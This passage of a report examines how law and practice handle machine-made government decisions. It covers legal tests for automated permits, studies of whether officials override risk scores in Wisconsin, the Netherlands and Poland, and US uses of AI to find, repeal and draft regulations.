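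The answers differ as the city's procedure changes:

| How the city issues the permit | Section 35a | Italian rules | Article 22 of the GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official follows the score without checking | Does not apply | Breach, because nobody really decided | Automated decision if the score normally settles the result, so a law must authorise it |
| An official studies the file and could reject the score | Does not apply | Allowed if the city can explain the score | Probably not an automated decision |
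| The AI system issues it, and the law says "may" | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed if a law authorises it and protects applicants |
| The AI system issues it, and the law fixes every condition | Allowed if a legal provision permits it | Prohibited | Allowed if a law authorises it and protects applicants |

In the first row, the permit is machine-made despite the official's signature. The CJEU's test comes closest to classifying it that way, but applying the test requires evidence about many cases, which a single applicant will rarely have. Section 35a is much easier to apply from the text of the law alone, but it does not cover this case.

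### How an authority could evade each test

The easiest way around section 35a is to add an official who clicks "approve". The act is then no longer fully automated, even if the official has only four seconds for each file. The Dutch student grant system had reached this stage in the early 1980s. A legislature can also remove the city's discretion by replacing "may" with "must grant at 60 or above". Australia's aged care rules similarly bind the delegate to the algorithm's result, so they would probably satisfy the German condition.

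Changing the law in this way is not always an evasion, because an elected legislature that debates the number 60 and writes it into a statute has made the choice openly, and voters can object. It is much worse if the statute refers only to "the score" and leaves the criteria outside the law, as may have happened with Australia's aged care equations. Section 35a would be more effective if it also required the permitting law to contain the criteria.

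An authority can evade the Italian rules by making the official's power to depart from a score too burdensome to use. It might require a two-page justification for every departure and none for following the score, while formally leaving the official free to decide either way. A court should therefore look at the time allowed for each file, the instructions and what happened to officials who disagreed. An authority could also replace its AI system with fixed rules copied from the patterns the system had found. Article 14 would then no longer apply, but the Council of State's principles still would.

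The CJEU's test is harder to evade through paperwork because it depends on what officials do. But "strongly" has no numerical threshold. An authority could tell officials to depart from the score in one case out of ten, choose cases where little was at stake, and cite the 10 per cent as proof of independence. It could also split one score into five so that no single number appeared decisive. The food seller would lose the protection of Article 22 if she applied through a limited company, because the GDPR protects only living people.

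The permit register would expose some of these tricks. If the city recorded each score, the official's decision, the time spent on the file and the reason for any departure from the score, a court could see whether officials really disagreed with the scores, and whether they did so in cases that mattered. A rejected applicant could then ask for the figures for cases near the cut-off, without having to prove what the official was thinking.

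## Wisconsin, the Netherlands and Poland: whether officials depart from machine advice

A law can give the official in the permit office the power to refuse at a score of 62, but only good records or an experiment can show whether the official uses that power. An official with automation bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject correct advice. Officials may also rely on advice selectively, following it when it fits what they already believe.

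### A judge who saw the score in half the cases

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a short hearing to decide whether the person can go free until trial on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or must deposit cash. Court staff use the person's age and criminal history to calculate the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail, but the judge may ignore the recommendation.

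*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of such a score in real hearings. Staff gave the judge a printout with the score and the recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit. Only one clerk knew which numbers were coming up, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The first 12 months produced 1,891 cases.

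The judge granted exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, and Imai and colleagues concluded that the score had little overall effect. But equal totals can hide changes in individual cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the formula's recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw. Their counts give the following picture:

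| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge's decision differed from the recommendation | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |
| Judge required cash where the formula recommended cash | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Judge required cash where the formula recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The printout seems to have made the judge somewhat stricter with people for whom the formula recommended cash bail and somewhat more lenient with the rest. The two shifts cancelled out in the totals. The judge still rejected almost half of the recommendations for cash bail.

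The judge agreed with the formula in 75.5 per cent of cases with a printout of its advice and in 69.9 per cent of cases where the advice was hidden. Most of the agreement arose because the judge and the formula drew similar conclusions about the same people, and the machine's support changed few decisions. Without the hidden group for comparison, the 75.5 per cent figure might suggest that the judge was simply approving whatever the formula advised.

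### Did the advice improve the decisions?

If the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Some people given cash bail would have come to court without it, but nobody can identify them from the records.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way around this. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then misses court, and cash bail for someone who would have come on a signature bond. Let p be the share of all arrested people who would come to court on a signature bond. Then

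error rate = (share given a signature bond who missed court) + [p − (share given a signature bond who came)]

where both shares are of all cases in the group. Nobody knows p, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it disappears when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The method also requires that seeing the score affects people's behaviour only through the judge's decision.

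In the group with the printout, 221 people with signature bonds missed a court date and 484 did not. In the other group the numbers were 218 and 487. The difference in error rates is therefore

(221 − 484)/948 − (218 − 487)/943 ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points more errors with the score. The same sum for new crimes gives 1.7 points fewer. Chance could easily produce either figure. Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement, although a trial of this size could have missed a gain of a few points.

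If the formula's recommendations had been final, it would have done worse than the judge on both missed court dates and violent crime, mainly because it would have led to cash bail for more people who posed no problem. The results differ only in cases where the judge departed from the advice, so on these two measures the departures must have removed more errors than they added. This conclusion counts both kinds of error equally, and a county that feared a violent crime much more than a needless demand for bail might still prefer the stricter formula.

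Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a language model did worse than the judge, but they tested it no later than October 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

The trial's main weakness is that the analysis covers one judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. An official who had only the score would find it much harder to disagree with it.

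Later research suggests the Wisconsin result is fairly typical of American courts. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in criminal justice and concluded that the scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the Wisconsin score, held in Utah, to look for better decision rules.

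### Advice that fits what people already believe

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, which they published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction about a person and other information that gave them reason to doubt it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

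The second experiment, with 904 participants, produced the same result. It also varied whether the prediction matched a stereotype about the person's group. Participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted the stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants. They did not favour the algorithm over the expert, and they did not rely selectively on advice that matched a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used an algorithm with discriminatory effects to check claims for childcare benefits. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no comparable group of civil servants who had not heard of the scandal.

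These experiments test whether people trust a machine more than a person. They do not establish that people resist bad advice, because someone who defers too readily to both experts and algorithms would respond to them in the same way. The decisions also did not affect a real claimant. In a separate Dutch experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen in 2023, police officers trusted AI recommendations that confirmed their own professional judgement. An officer who trusts advice on that basis keeps control of the decision but gets little help in noticing a mistake.

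European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested selective reliance in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant performed well. The researchers randomly assigned participants no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate.

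Participants followed the two systems equally often, but they did not follow either very often. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed whom participants chose. Those without AI somewhat favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. A machine can therefore change the results for a whole group even when people often reject its advice.

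The participants were not public officials, who are not usually paid according to how well an applicant performs. But their interviews suggest a problem that public bodies share, because participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the machine's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the study, recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases.

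### Poland: four minutes to question a machine

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised work. About a third of the unemployed were in the third profile, for which most job centres offered almost nothing. The program scored the answers to 24 questions, eight taken from existing records and 16 entered by a counsellor during an interview.

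Counsellors could change the result but hardly ever did. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures that put the share of altered profiles at 0.58 per cent. Their later research put it below 4 per cent. According to the ministry, 49.3 per cent of counsellors had altered a profile at least once, so many knew how to use the override.

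Accepting the result was much easier than changing it. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, and the software displayed a green warning that it registered every change. The ministry could inspect those changes. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews lasted at most four minutes, or about 15 seconds a question. Counsellors each looked after an average of 234 unemployed people when the system began. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

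No job centre hid the result from a random group of counsellors, so nobody can calculate how often they would have chosen the same profile without seeing it. But their agreement with the program probably did not reflect much confidence in it. In the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted changes. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, attributes the quality of oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology as well as to the limits of human attention.

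The override count also leaves out what counsellors did before the program produced its result. The list of 22 reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so some counsellors ticked "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for a homeless person. One strategy was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the scoring would otherwise have produced. Counsellors therefore had more influence than 0.58 per cent suggests, but they used some of it out of sight of supervisors and of claimants, who could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked.

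Ministry officials had made a bigger choice by tuning the formula to put 60 per cent of people in the second profile and 20 per cent in each of the other two, according to internal documents that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025) obtained for *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. The ministry later changed the target to 70 per cent in the second profile and 15 per cent in each of the others. It estimated that this would affect the classification of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed. The statute required job centres to match help to each person's needs and did not mention quotas.

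The ministry changed the rule that the program applied while the legal text stayed the same. No counsellor could have corrected this failure of rule continuity, because even careful study of one person's file would not have revealed the change.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled on the system in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* on 6 June 2018, after a complaint from the country's human rights ombudsman. The judges unanimously struck down the provision that let a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, determine what personal data the program used. They left the provision in force for another 12 months. They also held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile.

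The tribunal did not decide whether counsellors were really making the decisions. Parliament could in principle have fixed the defect by moving the list of data into the statute, and the four-minute interviews could have continued. The government instead abolished profiling in 2019.

### What 20 overrides in 1,000 cases can mean

Suppose a program recommends approval or refusal in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Officials override 20 of its recommendations. With only two possible results, overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one creates a new mistake. If h of the 20 overrides fall on wrong recommendations, the number of mistakes at the end is

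100 − h + (20 − h) = 120 − 2h

| Where the 20 overrides fall | Corrected | Added | Mistakes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on wrong recommendations | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Half on wrong ones | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| At random | 2 | 18 | 116 |
| All on right recommendations | 0 | 20 | 120 |

The override rate is 2 per cent in every row, so the agency cannot use it to judge whether its officials are helping. Officials improve on the program only if more than half of their overrides are correct. This is hard because the program is right nine times out of ten, so an official who overrides it on a vague doubt will usually be wrong.

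The override rate does limit how many mistakes officials can correct. If the program made 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases, 20 overrides could correct at most 20 of them. At the Polish rate of 0.58 per cent, officials would correct at most about six. If the program made only six mistakes, however, the same rate could mean that officials caught them all.

A low rate of departure may therefore mean that the advice is good, that officials defer to it, or that they have too much to lose by departing from it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how an operator may hesitate to override the machine in case it later proves right. Others feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles complex data. The EDPS recommends that organisations presume decisions are automated where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is close to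 the *SCHUFA* test, though the EDPS offers it as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

An agency can separate these explanations by copying the Wisconsin design. It could hide the recommendation from officials in 100 randomly chosen cases out of every 1,000. If their decisions differ from the program's recommendation in 12 per cent of those cases but only 2 per cent of the others, seeing the recommendation changes about one decision in ten. Reviewers who don't know which group each case came from could then examine a sample from both to find out whether those changes are improvements.

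To measure how much the written justification deters officials from departing from the machine's advice, the agency could stop requiring it for a randomly chosen group of them. If that group's override rate rose from 2 to 9 per cent, the requirement would have been preventing overrides in about 7 per cent of cases. Justifications are still useful to applicants and courts, so a fairer rule might require a short reason for every refusal, whether or not the official followed the machine's advice.

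Overriding machine advice more often can make decisions worse, because people also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. These percentages are shares of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they understate how often people followed incorrect advice when they received it. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The cadets seem to have been better only at spotting bad advice, since they had no similar advantage in accepting good advice. Caseworkers with 234 clients may also respond differently from cadets.

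The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Language models may change the effort involved in agreeing or disagreeing with a recommendation, which mattered in Poland. An official given a risk score still has to write the reasons for a decision, but a language model can write fluent paragraphs supporting its recommendation. The official can then agree by signing, but has to write a rebuttal to disagree. If the agency set it up to do so, the model could also draft the case against its recommendation, which would make disagreeing easier.

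### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. People are poor at judging when a prediction is accurate, so they discount good advice and rely on bad advice. Police officers have followed incorrect advice that they were free to reject. American judges often depart from risk scores, but Green says this typically makes the results worse.

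The second, political step in Green's argument is that if people cannot reliably correct an algorithm, a rule that someone must check it gives the public false security. An agency can then adopt a system it could not have defended on its own merits. When the system harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who signed. In Poland, that official would have been a counsellor who had four minutes and saw a green warning on the screen.

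Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case. The Polish ministry would have struggled to meet these requirements, since it did not disclose even how the scoring worked until it was taken to court.

The best evidence against Green's first step comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some incorrect scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares what staff did when the scores were correct and when they were incorrect. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's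 approval. They had other information about the family and evidently used it.

The faulty scores were not randomly assigned, and although staff caught more of the errors, they may not have caught most of them. Still, the study shows that staff do not always defer to a machine's score. The Wisconsin judge did not always defer either, and the judge's departures improved on the formula.

Neither case answers Green's second step. Officials who correct 20 mistakes out of 100 help 20 people, but the agency may use their presence to excuse the other 80. Whether the oversight rule is worth having depends on what the agency would do without it. If the agency would abandon the system, the rule has helped to keep 80 mistakes in place, but if it would run the system with no human check, abolishing the rule would add 20 more. In Australia's aged care assessments, the law allows no override of the funding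 level, and the government has kept the algorithm running.

Allegheny may also have benefited from staff who had decided cases before the tool arrived. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the study notes that overriding works better where people have training and experience in deciding without an automated system. Their successors may never have judged a case without a score, so an agency that wants the override to remain useful for decades would have to keep giving new staff some cases to decide on their own.

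## United States: AI that searches, deletes and drafts regulations

An official who accepts a badly drafted regulation changes the law for everyone it covers, and so can harm many more people than a caseworker who accepts a wrong score for one claimant. Some American governments use AI only to search their laws for outdated provisions. Since 2025, federal officials have also used it to recommend which regulations to repeal, and the Department of Transportation has begun using it to draft new ones.

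### Searching 16 million words of city law

San Francisco's municipal code and resolutions contain nearly 16 million words, and in 2024 a civil grand jury found that the city had no accurate list of its commissions. RegLab, a research group at Stanford University, built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), a search tool for such problems. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works.

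The software first splits the legal code into pieces of about 1,000 words. It attaches to each piece the headings above it, the definitions that apply to it and the opening words of any list it belongs to, because a clause from the middle of a statute often makes no sense alone. A researcher describes what to look for, and a language model turns the description into detailed criteria. In the search for commissions, city officials had to decide whether a temporary working group counted, and they decided that it did. A broad keyword filter then picks out several thousand candidates. The model classifies each one and writes an explanation that the researcher can check.

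Surani and colleagues tested the tool on federal crimes, reports that agencies owe to Congress, and San Francisco's commissions. It found 99.5 to 100 per cent of the provisions on existing lists. Of 50 results sampled from each search, 94 to 98 per cent were relevant. The tool also found 514 sections creating federal crimes that the best earlier survey had missed. But its keyword filter may still miss the same oddly worded provisions that human searchers missed.

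Comparing the laws of 50 states is harder. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) found that the best general-purpose model tested correctly answered 68 per cent of questions about state unemployment insurance. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and two commercial tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about the same subject. STARA's answers matched the federal government's survey on 83 per cent of the questions, Lexis+ AI's on 64 per cent and Westlaw AI's on 58 per cent.

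Many of STARA's apparent mistakes turned out to be omissions by the government lawyers, who spend more than six months on each survey. Correcting for these omissions raised its score to 92 per cent. Afane and colleagues did not correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way, so only the uncorrected scores can be compared fairly.

### From a list of reports to a 362-page ordinance

The San Francisco city attorney's office used STARA to find every report that city law requires departments to write. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), there were 528, and the city could readily amend 488 of them. Lawyers worked with the departments to decide which of these were still useful, then proposed deleting 140, changing 34 and leaving the other 314 as they were. One of the 140 was a biennial report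 on zones for newspaper racks, although the city had removed all the racks.

Up to this point, the decisions were machine-supported, because STARA produced the list and people who knew the reports chose what to cut. The difficulty came when elected supervisors had to vote on the cuts.

By June 2026 the ordinance was 362 pages long. The board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, warned that she and a member of her staff could not always tell what it changed, and that the official summary omitted some changes, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026). Supervisor Myrna Melgar used the AI model Claude to understand the text and found changes she thought needed scrutiny, including one about tracking whether women receive the same pay as men.

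The board postponed the vote for two weeks and restored several reports, including some on domestic violence and sexual harassment. It then passed the ordinance seven to four. The city will now audit its use of surveillance technology every five years instead of every year. One supervisor opposed this change on civil liberties grounds. Melgar agreed with most of the ordinance but voted against it because she thought getting rid of reports was a policy decision that needed a better process, according to Mission Local.

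She had a good point, because a single vote covered two different kinds of change. Anyone can confirm that the newspaper racks are gone, but how often the city should audit surveillance depends on how far it trusts its police. AI had made it much easier to find provisions to change, but the supervisors had no extra time to read them. The board could have passed the obsolete items together and voted separately on the disputed ones.

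In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, extended the idea to a whole state's regulations by launching a pilot that his office called the first of its kind in *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (2025). AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps without further instructions, would scan all regulations and guidance for redundancy, unclear language and conflicts with statutes, according to PYMNTS's *Virginia Becomes First State to Use Agentic AI for Regulatory Streamlining*.

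Virginia had already streamlined 26.8 per cent of its regulatory requirements before the AI review, according to Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to ‘supercharge’ streamlining regulatory requirements* (2025). By the end of Youngkin's term, the Virginia Office of Regulatory Management put the total at 35 per cent of regulations. If the two figures count the same thing, about three-quarters of the work came before the AI review. State agencies took part in the work throughout.

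### The plan to delete half of all federal regulations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) proposed to use AI to cut half of all federal regulations, about 100,000 out of 200,000, by January 2026, according to The Guardian's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations* (2025). DOGE was a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in the first months of Donald Trump's second term.

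By July 2025 the tool had processed 1,083 sections at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. One HUD employee complained that in several places the tool had misread the law and wrongly marked the drafters' understanding of it as mistaken, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. The Daily Beast reports that HUD replied that it did not intend the tool to replace its staff's judgement.

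HUD's instructions to staff later became public through a freedom of information request. HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) contains a guide and slides for a version named after a DOGE associate, Christopher Sweet. The tool compared each section of a regulation with the statutes cited as its legal basis, then filled in a spreadsheet with its findings on whether a statute required the section. Staff marked each finding "agree" or "disagree". The tool could then draft the legal documents for a repeal.

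The slides promised that agency staff would make all the decisions, but the guide told them to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case". A reviewer had to write three or four sentences to keep a section that the tool proposed deleting, but only one to delete a section that it had marked to keep. Polish job counsellors also had to justify their overrides, but HUD's requirement was uneven, so tired or hurried reviewers would tend to delete too much.

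### When a statute does not require a rule

Congress sometimes orders an agency to make a particular rule, but often it only gives the agency power to make the rules it considers necessary. Suppose a statute says that the housing secretary "may" set heating standards for subsidised flats, and the secretary requires a yearly boiler inspection. The statute does not require the inspection, so the tool would be right to answer "no". But the inspection is still lawful, because Congress left the choice to the secretary.

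A later secretary may be free to repeal it, perhaps because inspections cost more than they are worth. Someone then has to weigh the cost against the danger to tenants. Although the guide let reviewers keep a section that was "necessary for another reason", it made repeal the default for any rule that Congress had permitted but not required.

Many cases are less clear than this one. If the statute says that the secretary "shall ensure safe heating", a lawyer has to interpret "safe" before deciding whether the inspection is required. The guide listed nine criteria for this work, drawn from an executive order and from *Loper Bright* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court held that courts may not defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the statute is ambiguous. One criterion was whether a regulation had a clear basis in the "best reading" of its statute, and federal judges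 often disagree about that. Another covered rules whose costs to private parties appeared to outweigh their public benefits, which is a policy judgement.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* quotes a former Labor Department official as saying it was "just infeasible" for a language model to make reasoned judgements about *Loper Bright*. That now seems too pessimistic, given how quickly the models have improved at legal work. But even a model that reasoned as well as an appeals judge would have no legal power to decide what a statute means or whether boiler inspections are worth the money.

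It is unclear whether HUD ever repealed a rule on the tool's advice. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents or the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. HUD's inventory of its AI uses does not list the tool. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, has sued four agencies for records about AI and deregulation.

The wider plan fell far short of its target. The White House counted 646 deregulatory actions through October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026). One action can repeal several rules, but each would have had to repeal about 155 to reach the target of 100,000 rules. By mid-March 2026, Bloomberg Law found at least 17 actions that the government expected to affect the economy by $100 million or more. A likely reason is that an agency must usually follow the same procedure to repeal a regulation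 as to make one, and AI shortens only some of the steps.

### A draft regulation in 20 minutes

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use its version of Google's Gemini to write regulations. The department's rules help keep aircraft and gas pipelines safe. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. He said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft.

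In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and typed keywords into Gemini. The result looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency explains a planned rule to the public. But one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. The presenter was not very worried about mistakes, since staff would correct them, and reportedly called most of what goes into the explanatory preambles "word salad".

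Officials wanted speed above all, because a complex regulation can take years. According to notes of a January meeting, Zerzan said, "We want good enough," and added that the department was "flooding the zone". Staff objected that rule-writing requires knowledge of the subject, the statutes and past court cases, and that an oversight could kill people. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers, leaving fewer people to check the drafts.

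ProPublica relied on meeting notes, records and accounts from six employees, some of whom were recalling a presentation from the month before. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider federal effort, and one called the claim "very much a marketing thing".

A staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which had not been published at the time. It is unclear whether the department has since published that rule or any other that Gemini drafted.

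In April 2026 the department revised its general procedures for making rules. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026) requires it to identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke for each significant new regulation and to give an extra round of public notice for the costliest rules. The preamble's discussion of rulemaking procedures does not mention AI. The department had proposed the changes in May 2025, and Horton said the Gemini plan was not in development when he left that August. At a commenter's request, the department also agreed to publish the complaints it relies on when it makes a rule, or a summary of them, and it could have promised the same for AI prompts and drafts.

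### Reasoned decisions and the duty to consider comments

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency must generally publish a proposed rule, invite public comment and issue a final rule with its reasons. It must respond to significant comments and may not fully prejudge the outcome. A court can set the rule aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem, relied on factors that Congress did not intend, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

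Ascher (2026), a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that an agency cannot meet these duties by proofreading a model's output. Its staff would have to confirm for themselves that the reasoning is complete and reliable. Ascher calls this argument reasonable but untested. Testing it will be difficult because of several Supreme Court decisions between 1936 and 1941 in a dispute over livestock.

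The secretary of agriculture capped the fees that agents could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect and sift the evidence, but the person who made the decision had to consider it.

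The dispute returned to the court in 1941, after the agents' lawyers had questioned the secretary at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The court held that the questioning should never have happened. Judges should not "probe the mental processes" of such an official, just as nobody may question a judge about how he reached a decision.

The official therefore has to consider the evidence, but a challenger usually cannot ask whether he did. In 1974 a federal appeals court refused to let vitamin companies question a new head of the Food and Drug Administration, who had signed complex regulations within two weeks of taking office. This restraint is justified because nearly every major rule has opponents, and officials who had to testify about each one would have little time for anything else.

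### Why a machine-made rule is hard to detect

Agency heads have long signed rules written by other public employees, who had read the comments and could object to a bad idea. If Gemini writes the rule and the staff only proofread it, no one in the agency may have weighed the evidence.

The published rule would not reveal this. It would carry an official's name and pages of orderly reasons. When people had to write those pages, the quality of the writing was at least some evidence that somebody had thought about the problem. A language model can produce them whether or not anyone has. Challengers can still attack an invented citation or a bad calculation, but better models make fewer of these errors. Agencies usually leave internal drafts out of the record they give the court, and they would probably leave out the prompts too.

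A challenger needs to show strong signs of bad faith before a court will look behind the official explanation. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence suggested that the reason was contrived. Meeting notes like those ProPublica obtained might help a challenger, although a general wish for "good enough" rules does not prove that nobody considered a particular rule.

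### The ruling on ChatGPT and humanities grants

Challengers did get such evidence in a case about grants. In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. Two DOGE officials, Fox and Cavanaugh, had used ChatGPT, with answers limited to 120 characters, to identify projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Fox testified that he had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and had no idea how it understood the term, according to Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*.

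In May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal district court in New York ruled the cancellations unlawful. She saw "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT" (quoted in The Verge Today, *Doge chatgpt grants canceled*, 2026). She also found no evidence that either man had meaningfully checked whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense. Under this ruling, an agency cannot blame its software for a discriminatory choice.

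But the cancellations would have been unlawful even if Fox and Cavanaugh had read every application. Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* reports McMahon's finding that DOGE, not the NEH's chairperson, had cancelled the grants. No statute gave DOGE that power.

The ruling may also be of limited use in challenging a regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) lists the grounds as free speech, equal protection and the lack of statutory authority, although Techdirt presents the ruling as a finding that the cuts were arbitrary and capricious. A claim that the government punished certain viewpoints depends on the government's motives, so testimony about those motives is easier to justify. A company that thinks a pipeline rule is badly reasoned would have more trouble getting the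 people who wrote it to testify.

### Sorting comments from the public

Agencies already use AI to process public comments, which can number in the hundreds of thousands for a single rule. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether each commenter supports a proposal, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments by topic and sentiment. In its slides for HUD, DOGE allowed agency lawyers ten hours per section to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments by hand, and 12 minutes with AI. For a rule with one section, ten hours works out to about a third of a second per comment.

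Counting supporters and opponents does little to meet the legal duty, because agencies don't decide rules by vote. One engineer's comment that a required valve fails in cold weather may matter more than 10,000 identical letters. The tool has to find that comment, and the agency has to know whether the tool found it.

Suppose 50,000 people comment and 40 of them raise objections that the agency must answer. A tool that finds 98 per cent of these objections will miss about one. If staff then check a random sample of 500 comments, they have a 1 per cent chance of finding the missed objection. If the agency leaves it unanswered, a court could strike down the rule.

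Ascher proposes better checks in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. An agency could run the tool on comments from a past rule and compare the result with its own earlier analysis, or test whether the tool's summary includes comments that staff independently picked out as important. The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* describes similar proposals by Lucas Thevenard of George Washington University, who also suggests that agencies publish their prompts and methods. The engineer could then see whether the agency had asked the tool for technical objections or only for a count of opinions.

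### The case for drafting with AI

Slow rulemaking also does harm. If a regulation requires outdated safety equipment, people may get hurt during the years it takes to replace the regulation. AI can shorten the research and writing, suggest plainer wording, and find every other provision that a change would affect. It could also have warned Australian officials that their job seeker software no longer matched the statute. The United Arab Emirates also hopes to make laws faster by using AI to draft them.

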